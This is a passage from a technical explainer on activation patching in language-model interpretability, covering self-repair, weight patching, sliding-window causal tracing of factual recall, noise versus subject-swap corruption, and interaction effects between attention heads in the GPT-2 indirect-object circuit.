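| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, silencing these heads has a slightly negative total effect, meaning that the model favours the right name slightly more. A ranking by total effect would make these heads look useless, even though they directly supply 0.8 logits of the answer. In the 12B model, about two thirds of the loss from silencing the heads reaches the output. The same direct contribution can therefore produce very different total effects, depending on how the rest of the model responds, and a ranking by total effect in a small model may not hold in a larger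 one.

Much of the difference comes from suppression. In the 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the right answer in a normal run, so the answer can regain a lot when the signal they respond to weakens. In the 12B model they subtract only about 0.2. Backup heads still matter in the 12B model. The net direct contribution of the responding heads rose by just 0.07 logits, yet preventing selected backup heads from responding made the damage 0.30 logits worse. So direct contributions can understate the importance of the repair, just as they understate that of content gatherers.

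A constant opposing influence would look the same as "repair", a word that suggests a reaction to damage. Suppose one head adds 1 logit to the answer and a later head always subtracts 0.3 for every logit the first one adds. Patching the first head will then move the output by only 0.7 logits, though no component has switched on in response to the patch. The route through the later head has a negative share.

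Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved the signal in those neurons step by step from its clean value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions changed. Of the 81, 68 showed a reliable, roughly proportional response, whereas a component that switches on after damage should stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three of the steps predicted the responses at the steps between them well. Of the 68, 52 worked against the signal and 16 relayed it. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded proportionally, and all seven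 worked against the signal.

The result suggests that standing opposition is the better explanation for most of the components tested. It doesn't show that all self-repair has this cause, because 13 of the 81 and three of the ten heads failed the test, and the 81 were chosen because their weights point towards words for truth or falsehood.

The same opposition seems to occur in unpatched models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's output points partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated, −1 exactly opposite). GPT-2, which much of the early patching work used, is one of the two exceptions. The correction grows roughly in proportion to the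 previous layer's output, so patching a layer should also change how much the next one removes. Direct logit attribution would credit the first layer with its full output and attribute the removal to the second.

Self-repair makes the sum of total effects even harder to interpret. Relays push the sum above 1 and opposition lowers it, so scores that sum to about 1 may still count some signals twice and hide others.

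### Where a behaviour comes from

In the chain of relays, activation patching gives the component that first produces the signal the same score as every component that passes it on. The direct effect identifies only the last relay, which may be unrelated to where the behaviour originates. *Weight Patching* tries to find the origin by replacing a component's weights instead of its activations.

The method needs two models with the same architecture, here a base Llama model and its instruction-tuned version, at three sizes from 3 to 13 billion parameters. Both get the same prompt, which includes an instruction such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. The experimenters copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. They then measure how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer points in a direction associated with following the instruction. The score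 is the fraction of the difference between the two models on this measure that copying the weights recovers. For comparison, they also copy activations from the tuned model's run into the base model's run.

Copying a relay's activation from the tuned model gives a different score than copying its weights. The activation already contains the signal that earlier components produced, so copying it transfers that signal. Copying the weights transfers only what training changed in the relay itself, so a relay that training left unchanged scores 0.

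For the capital-letters instruction in the 3B model, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The experimenters conclude that the early neurons are the source of the signal and that the middle heads gather and route it.

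They then traced backwards from the 20 heads with the highest activation-patching scores to the neurons that supply them, and compared these with the neurons that weight patching had found. Over six instructions, the overlap averaged 35 percent in the 3B model, 34 percent in the 8B and 37 percent in the 13B. For the best-matching head it was between 54 and 57 percent. This supports the idea that the two methods find different stages of one process. However, the tracing score and the fast estimate used to screen neurons both multiply the change in a neuron's weights by a gradient. Neurons whose weights changed a lot in training would tend to rank highly on both, so some of the overlap may come from this shared calculation.

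The contrast between heads and neurons also depends partly on the design of the patching. It copies all of a neuron's weights from the tuned model but only a head's query and output weights, because in many models several heads share key and value weights, and copying those would alter the other heads too. A head's score may therefore understate what training changed there. A component whose new weights work only together with new weights elsewhere can also score 0, so a low weight-patching score doesn't prove that a component merely relays a signal.

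## Patching several layers at once: the case of factual recall

Copying one MLP's clean output into a corrupted run often changes almost nothing, even when the MLPs matter a great deal as a group. Researchers therefore often patch a block of adjacent layers together, centring the block on each layer in turn. This is called sliding-window patching, and its best-known use is a search for where a language model stores facts.

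### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they kept the prompt but added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, here the Space Needle. Across 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a drop they report as 18.6 percentage points.

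They then restored clean activations and measured how far the probability rose, a procedure they named causal tracing. For the residual stream, they restored one token at one layer at a time. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had "generally negligible" effects, so for these they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at one token, from four layers below a central layer to five above it.

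| What they restored | Where the effect peaked | Rise in probability (points) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual state | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 | 0.47 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last token of the subject, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the subject | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | 8.0 | 0.43 |

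The patches in the first two rows overlap little. The MLP window covers layers 13 to 22, so only three of its ten outputs are part of the residual state after layer 15. After a residual patch, the model recomputes the other seven from the restored state. The two rows therefore don't show that the MLPs supply about three quarters of what the residual state carries.

Even the order of the first two rows is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives 15.0 percent as the probability after the best residual patch, which would make the rise 6.5 points and remove the difference. The appendix also reports that when the most effective location is chosen separately for each fact, the best MLP window raises the probability to 23.6 percent on average, compared with 19.5 percent for the best residual state at the subject's last token.

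The second and third rows are easier to compare because both patches cover ten layers at the same token. They suggest that MLPs matter more than attention at that token. The fourth row shows that attention matters just as much elsewhere in the prompt.

A further test gives better evidence for the MLPs. Meng and colleagues again restored single residual states, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern. The patched unit is the same with and without the freezing, so the difference must come from the MLPs. But the test freezes the MLPs together, so it can't show which layers are responsible for the effect.

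From these results they proposed that models recall facts in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, not that each fact has its own layer.

### Windows compared with single layers

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of this pattern depends on patching windows of layers. They patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL one at a time at the subject's last token, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the total with the effect of patching the same number of layers together. With the original noise and probability metric, the peak effect of patching 3, 5 and 10 layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15.

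They suggest two causes. One is that a window blocks corrupted signals inside it, whereas if only one MLP is clean, the next ones still write corrupted outputs. The other is that several layers may jointly compute something that none can alone, such as a large boost to the right answer's logit.

In the toy model with head A and MLP B, the comparison comes out the other way. Patching both together has an effect of 1, less than the sum of 1.6. The route formula for linear models shows when a window $W$ can exceed its sum. A joint patch counts each route once if it passes through any layer of the window, while the sum counts it once for every such layer. With $k_p$ now standing for the number of window layers on route $p$,

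$$E(W) - \sum_{i \in W} E(i) = -\sum_{p:\, k_p \ge 2} (k_p - 1)\, w_p$$

In a linear model, patching the window therefore has a larger effect than the sum of the single-layer patches only if the routes through two or more of its layers contribute negatively on balance, which happens when later layers counteract earlier ones. Suppose one MLP adds 2 to the output and the next subtracts half of that, so the clean output is 1 and the corrupted output is 0. Patching the first alone has an effect of 1 and patching the second alone has an effect of −1. These sum to 0, but patching both has an effect of 1. Blocking corrupted outputs does not by itself make the window's effect exceed the sum, because each single-layer patch already blocks its own layer's corrupted output.

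Opposition between layers may not be the main reason here, since Patrawala and colleagues found that GPT-2 is one of the few model families whose successive layers do not generally correct each other. The alternative is that the model or the metric is nonlinear. For example, a later layer might respond only when several MLPs together make a signal strong enough.

Measuring effects in probability can also make the joint effect exceed the sum of the single-layer effects, even if the layers don't interact. Suppose the answer to a fact has a probability of 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, and each of ten MLPs adds 0.065 to its logit, regardless of the others. Patching one MLP raises the probability by about 0.52 points, so the single-layer effects add up to 5.2 points. Patching all ten raises it by 6.6 points, or 1.27 times as much, because the same increase in the logit has a larger effect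 at a higher starting probability. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda found that the effect of patching a window of layers typically exceeded the sum by at least 20 percent with the logit difference too.

The window's score correctly measures what its ten layers do together, but crediting that score to the centre layer is a mistake. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so the curve of window scores will be smooth even if the single-layer effects are not.

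Windows also distort the curve near the first and last layers, where part of the window would fall outside the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports this in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. A window centred on layer 1 restored only layers 1 to 5, while one centred on layer 5 restored layers 1 to 10. Many facts therefore seemed to peak at layer 5. With smaller windows, these peaks moved towards layer 1, and a similar cluster at layer 24 moved towards layer 28.

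Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) followed this advice. It found only marginal single-layer effects, so it moved to a 2 × 2 window and avoided larger ones because they might inflate the result.

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the ten-layer window for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because restoring individual MLPs had minimal effect, and found consistently positive effects for layers 0 to 10. The window covers nearly a third of this model's 32 layers, compared with about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's 48. If the layer numbers refer to window centres, the highest window reaches layer 15, so the "early" layers include half of the model.

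A wider window doesn't always have a larger effect. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) patched MLP outputs from text-only models into the vision-language models built from them. Recovery was best when the patch covered a limited range of early layers, and declined as the range grew. The researchers infer that the early MLPs matter most for recall. Recovery could also decline because the patched activations disrupt later layers, which have adapted to the vision-language model.

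Some studies apply windows to the residual stream, where they work differently. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) replaces the states of selected tokens at two or four consecutive layers. The last of these states already contains what the earlier ones contributed at the same token, so replacing the earlier ones matters only because other tokens can take in clean information from them before the window ends. The paper rightly warns that a larger window effect shows accumulated recovery, not that every layer in the window does the same thing.

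### Noise compared with a different subject

The choice of corruption changes the peak even more than the choice of window. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared adding Gaussian noise with swapping in another subject, such as the Kinkakuji Temple for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced peaks 2 to 5 times as high as swapping did, whichever metric they used. The peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but barely visible with swapped subjects.

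One reason may be that noise removes more information. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, but after noise the patch has to restore that too. If so, the two effects measure different things even when the patched layers are the same.

Noise also seems to disrupt the rest of the model. On the John-and-Mary task, Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers, the heads that copy the right name into the answer, give that name 0.58 of their attention on average in the clean run. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise makes the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, closed the whole gap after a swap (an effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

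Noise doesn't always give the higher peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping in other numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. No fixed correction factor would therefore make results from noise comparable with results from swapped prompts.

### Choosing a layer to edit

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis with their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in all test cases and in 96 percent of paraphrases. Edits generalized best around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results, and they took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

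That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested, for individual facts, whether an edit works better at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J with five-layer MLP windows and used ROME to edit each fact at several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

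The tracing effect hardly predicted this score. At layer 6, ROME's default layer, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change them at layer 6.

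This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact, and many of these combinations left more room for improvement. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. That maximum came from the task most like tracing, in which they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The results were similar when they restricted the analysis to 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers, and when they used ten-layer windows.

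They conclude that tracing finds where a representation carries information about the fact, while editing requires a place where a change will override that information. They still consider tracing useful because it pointed to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) questions whether a successful edit can confirm a location at all. Wang and Veitch developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one case they describe, the best edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the whole model. ROME's success at layer 18 is therefore weak evidence that facts are stored there, and its success at layer 6 is weak evidence against the tracing results.

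*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) later reported that edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. This supports using tracing to choose a generally good location for edits. It is also consistent with Hase and colleagues' main finding that tracing an individual fact adds almost nothing once the layer is known.

### The token, the module and the layers

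The original hypothesis named a token, a type of module and a range of layers, and each has fared differently in later tests.

The importance of the subject's last token depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of patching five-layer MLP windows over all layers. With swapped subjects, the total for the last subject token was 4.33 times that for the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more by the logit difference. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* also found much larger effects for tokens in the middle of a drug group's name than for its last token. Meng and colleagues had already noted exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the first word is enough for the model to recall the manufacturer.

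The role of MLPs seems to vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Early MLPs had large effects in the GPT and Llama families, consistent with the original work. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models based on them, early attention layers also had large effects, and in some of these models their effects were larger than those of the MLPs.

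A second test seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored a clean state, then set a module's output back to its corrupted value in the layers where the tracing effects were most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this reduced the restored effect by only 8 percent for attention, compared with 84 percent for the MLPs. They conclude that this test underestimates attention and rely instead on a third, in which zeroing five early attention layers at a time did substantial damage.

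The first two results are compatible. If early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token and the MLPs then process them, restoring attention's output will help a lot. But once the state at that token is clean, it already contains what attention gathered, so corrupting attention afterwards will do little harm. Both modules would then be necessary, at different stages. Zeroing early attention also did marked damage in one Llama model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the results don't divide strictly by model family.

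The claim about the middle layers has held up least well. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models and worked in two steps:

1. They found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the subject's representation, copying it unchanged into all later layers, without losing the right answer.
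2. They then tried to skip as many of the layers before it as possible. To test the fact that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German, they gave the skipped layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates.

On average, freezing was possible after layer 4.6 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and after layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, which is earlier than the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The smallest sets averaged 5.9 members in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a member. A single layer was therefore rarely enough, which fits the negligible single-layer effects in the original study. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than LLaMA, because 79 percent of the sets in Qwen skipped at least one layer, compared with 33 percent in LLaMA.

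For more than 80 percent of the facts in each model, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers that was enough on its own. These sets were longer and reached deeper into the model. This redundancy is one possible explanation for the editing results, since an edit can succeed at any stage the computation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. But they acknowledge that the model may never use the deeper layers in this way without intervention. The depth also depended on what they put into the skipped layers. In Llama, the second sets ended on average at layer 13.9 when they used another person's activations and at layer 17.7 when they used the subject's own earlier state.

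These patches replace the input to whole layers, so they cannot separate the effects of MLPs from those of attention. Together with the original freezing test, they support the claim that, in GPT and most Llama models, several MLPs in the first half of the network jointly turn the subject's name into a representation from which later layers can extract the answer. This claim is weaker than the one from 2022, and the evidence does not support the claim that a particular layer stores a particular fact.

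Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) still make the stronger claim in *CRAFT*, a study of medical models that wrongly trust misleading text over an image. They patched the whole output of one layer at a time and found a broad peak over layers 12 to 17 in one model and 14 to 20 in another. They contrast this "wideband" with factual recall, which they say "concentrates in narrow MLP bands", citing the 2022 study. But each point on that study's MLP curve comes from patching ten layers at once, which is more than the six and seven layers their wide bands span.

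## Why the effect of a group differs from the sum of its parts

Even in a linear model, the sum of single effects can differ from the joint effect when signals pass from one component to the next. In real models, a component's effect can also depend on the state of other parts of the model, as in the two earlier toy circuits. The table labels them AND, which needs both components A and B, and OR, which needs only one of them, and also gives scores for the pair. The output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

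| Arrangement | Patch | A alone | B alone | Sum | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | Noising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | Noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching both components always gives an effect of 1, because the output depends only on A and B. The sum of their individual effects depends on the type of pair and the direction of patching. For the AND pair it is 0 under denoising and 2 under noising, and for the OR pair these values are reversed. In the factual-recall experiments, a block of MLPs restores more when patched together than its layers do one by one, which resembles the AND pair under denoising.

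Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that such arrangements might occur in transformers when, for example, a head depends on an earlier head or redundant heads work in parallel. Real components rarely behave like perfect switches, so measuring the dependence requires a graded version of the table.

### The interaction term

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) separates the output of the patched component from its bypass, which is everything that travels around it. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer.

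Let $Y(m, b)$ be the output metric when the component has value $m$ and the bypass has value $b$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. $Y(1,1)$ is then the clean run, $Y(0,0)$ the corrupted run, $Y(1,0)$ the denoising run and $Y(0,1)$ the noising run. Before division by the gap, the two effects are

$$D = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0), \qquad N = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$$

and the difference between them is the interaction:

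$$N = D + \text{INT}, \qquad \text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call $D$ the pure indirect effect, because only the component changes while the bypass stays at its corrupted value. Noising measures this pure effect plus the interaction. The whole gap is the sum of the component's pure effect, the effect of making only the bypass clean, and the interaction.

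Denoising and noising each measure the component's effect in one particular state of the rest of the model. Both change only the component, but denoising holds the bypass at its corrupted value and noising holds it at its clean value. The formulas are symmetric, and $D = N - \text{INT}$ is as valid as $N = D + \text{INT}$. The denoising effect is therefore no truer than the noising effect, even though it is called "pure".

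Here is a worked case with one component and its bypass:

$$Y(m, b) = 0.3m + 0.2b + 0.5mb$$

The clean output is 1 and the corrupted output is 0. The last term contributes only when both values are clean, so the interaction is 0.5.

| Patch | Component | Bypass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Noising | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The sum of the individual denoising effects omits the interaction between components, and the sum of the individual noising effects counts it twice. The interaction is 1 in the AND arrangement and −1 in the OR arrangement.

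Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on its size:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_{\text{unit}} \rVert \, \lVert \delta_{\text{bypass}} \rVert \, \max \lVert H \rVert$$

The two $\delta$ terms are how much the component's output and the bypass's output change between the clean and corrupted runs. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream, and its norm measures the curvature of the rest of the model. The maximum is taken over the region between the four runs. If the rest of the model is linear in that region, the interaction is zero no matter how much the activations change.

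In the worked case, both changes have length 1 and $H$ has norm 0.5, so the interaction is as large as the bound allows. If the clean values of $m$ and $b$ were 0.5 instead of 1, the two separate contributions would halve, to 0.15 and 0.1, but the interaction would fall to a quarter of its size, 0.125. Its share of the gap would fall from a half to a third. This is why noising and denoising tend to give similar results when the clean and corrupted activations are close together.

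### Interaction and the size of the patch

The bound has a consequence for granularity. What follows is a deduction from it, not a measurement.

A patch of the full residual stream at every position has no bypass, so the interaction is zero and both directions score 1. For a single head, $\delta_{\text{unit}}$ is usually small, which limits the interaction. Intermediate units, such as the stream at one position, a whole attention layer or a block of MLPs, leave the most room for interaction because both the unit and its bypass can change a lot. Suppose a unit carries a fraction $f$ of the total change in the stream and its bypass carries the rest, both in the same direction. The bound on the interaction is then proportional to $f(1-f)$, which is 0.02 for a head that carries 2 percent of the change, 0.25 for a unit that carries half of it and 0 for the full stream.

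This does not make small units safer to rank, because a small head's pure effect shrinks along with its output and the interaction can still be many times larger. Depth also matters. $H$ describes only the part of the model after the patch, so two units of equal size at different depths can have very different interactions.

### How much the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every attention head by noising and by denoising on five tasks, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

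| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| John and Mary, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| John and Mary, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| John and Mary, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
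| Later year, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the later-year task, the model has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that agreement depends on how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The number of changed words is a poor guide to agreement, since the first task and the later-year task both change a single item. The correlations cover all heads, including the many with scores close to zero, so the low values partly reflect reordering among heads that hardly matter.

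But the most important heads also change rank. The next table shows seven heads from the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, with corrupted prompts in which no name repeats. Scores are in logits, and ranks are out of 144. In each head's label, the number before the dot is the layer, counted from 0.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name into the answer | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
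| 9.6 | Copies the right name into the answer | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup for the two above | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Lowers the logit of the right name | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

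Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising and third from last by noising. Copying its clean output into the corrupted run supplies the right name, but other heads also supply that name in the clean run, and corrupting head 9.6 there slightly improves the answer. In contrast, copying head 8.6's clean output into the corrupted run does almost nothing, but corrupting it in the clean run harms the answer more than corrupting any other head.

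The circuit's three heads in the last layer all have interactions of 0.021 or less. This is expected from the bound, because only one MLP and the final rescaling come after these heads.

The models that researchers use to test their methods can lack interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a network's weights. In 99 of them, every component had an interaction of practically zero. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add. A patching method that works well on such models may therefore fail on a trained one.

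### Cross-interactions within a group

Noising a group of components together brings in further terms. For a set $C$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

$$N(C) = \sum_{i \in C} N(i) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} X(T)$$

where $X(T)$ is the cross-interaction of the subset $T$. Writing $Y_R$ for the metric when the components in $R$ are corrupted and everything else runs normally,

$$X(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y_R$$

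The cross-interaction of a pair is the joint effect minus the two single effects. For three components, it is the joint effect minus the single effects and the three pairwise terms. Since $N(i) = D(i) + \text{INT}(i)$, the joint effect is the sum of the pure effects, each component's interaction with its bypass, and a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. A group of 26 heads has more than 67 million such subsets.

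A cross-interaction can arise without a nonlinearity. In the earlier toy model with head A and MLP B, the cross-interaction is −0.6, which is exactly the signal that passes through both components. Neither component interacts with its bypass, because the model is linear.

A negative cross-interaction can therefore mean that one component feeds the other or that the output requires both. A positive one can mean that the two are substitutes or that the later one opposes what the earlier one contributes. On the John-and-Mary task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired the four S-Inhibition heads, such as 8.6, with the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, as one would expect when one group feeds the other. The same four heads had positive cross-interactions with both heads that lower the correct name's logit. This is because those two heads have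 less to suppress when S-Inhibition fails, not because they are substitutes for it.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) separates cooperation from redundancy in ten heads on the same task. Cooperation was strongest between induction and S-Inhibition heads (0.383), with almost no redundancy. Redundancy was strongest between duplicate-token and induction heads (0.226), with no cooperation. This redundancy fits their known roles, since both types detect repeated names. The study also found heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 nearly undetectable by single-head patching. In the data from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, these heads have noising effects between 0.29 and 0.45, so how detectable they are depends on the set-up.

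The effect of corrupting two MLPs together can also be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. On the later-year task, corrupting the MLP of layer 1 in GPT-2 small lowers the metric by 0.374, and corrupting the MLP of layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The MLPs of layers 0 and 1 have a cross-interaction of −0.286, so the sum of their separate effects overestimates their joint effect.

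The largest discrepancy appears when Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the John-and-Mary circuit and the other 118.

| Corrupted heads | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head does less damage than corrupting the circuit alone, because the effect of corrupting the other heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Corrupting them causes a loss of 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact but restores 1.07 logits once the circuit is corrupted. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52.

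The 3.68 is probably the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The prompts in each pair share a template and therefore a last token, so corrupting every head's output should make the final vector identical to that of the corrupted run. If so, the circuit's noising effect is 1.29 and, by the identity for complementary patches, its denoising effect is 0.61. The effect size therefore depends on whether it is measured by noising or denoising, even for a circuit that researchers identified as a whole.

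### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* identified eight backup heads in this circuit by knocking out all three name movers at once and looking for heads whose effect then exceeded 2 percent of the normal logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a head and its backup to an OR gate, though the backup usually replaces only part of the lost contribution.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that knocking out the three name movers and the eight backups together changed the output by 1.30, while their eleven individual effects added up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the individual effects, so the excess isn't simply a result of removing eleven heads.

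The noising effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for these eleven heads add up to 0.65, which agrees well. Their denoising effects add up to 5.55, which is more than the whole gap of 3.68. Using these sums to estimate how much of the task the eleven heads perform would give 18 percent from noising and 151 percent from denoising.

Comparing each head's noising and denoising effects can miss backup heads. Head 11.2 scores −0.36 in both directions, so it looks harmful and has almost no interaction with its bypass. But its cross-interaction with the three name movers together is 0.596, so its noising effect becomes about +0.24 once they are corrupted. The interaction term does not capture this because it compares only two states of the rest of the model, all clean and all corrupted, while a backup matters when some components are clean and others are corrupted. Testing pairs of heads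 would also have missed it, since the cross-interaction of 11.2 with head 9.9 alone is only 0.008.

### Why the obvious remedies fail

One way to handle interaction between components is to rank them by denoising instead, which leaves the interaction out. This recovers the name movers and most of their backups but misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Only one of those nine, head 5.5, ranks in the top 26. Restoring one of these heads in a prompt without repeated names has little effect because the heads it works with are still corrupted. Noising finds these heads but ranks four of the eight backups and one of the three name movers outside the top 26.

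Choosing more similar prompts makes the two rankings agree, with a correlation of 0.919 for swapped names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that both rankings would then leave out the heads that detect the repetition. A prompt with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so the patch no longer tests for most of what those heads do. This narrower test is why the interaction disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model, partly because such changes make denoising more sensitive and noising less so, but they recommend a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit.

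Researchers can also change the unit of analysis. Patching a whole group includes the interactions among its members, which helps if the researcher already knows which components belong together. The group still interacts with everything outside it, as the 26-head circuit does. Using smaller units only increases the number of subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations.

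They suggest reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. For a single component, this takes only one more patched run than measuring either direction alone. A small interaction means the component's effect is about the same whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted. The effect can still differ when the rest of the model is in a state between the two, as head 11.2 shows.

### Sums over heads and sums over neurons

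In some experiments, the individual effects add up to roughly the group effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in five GPT-2 models of different sizes. They gave the models sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and patched in each head's attention weights from the same sentence with "he" in place of "she". The sum of the single-head effects differed from the effect of patching all heads together by 0.7 to 11.3 percent. They concluded that the heads work largely independently.

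The result for neurons was very different. A neuron here is one number in a layer's representation of a profession word, such as "nurse" in "The nurse said that". The patch replaces that number with its value from "The man said that".

| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | All neurons together |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
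| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

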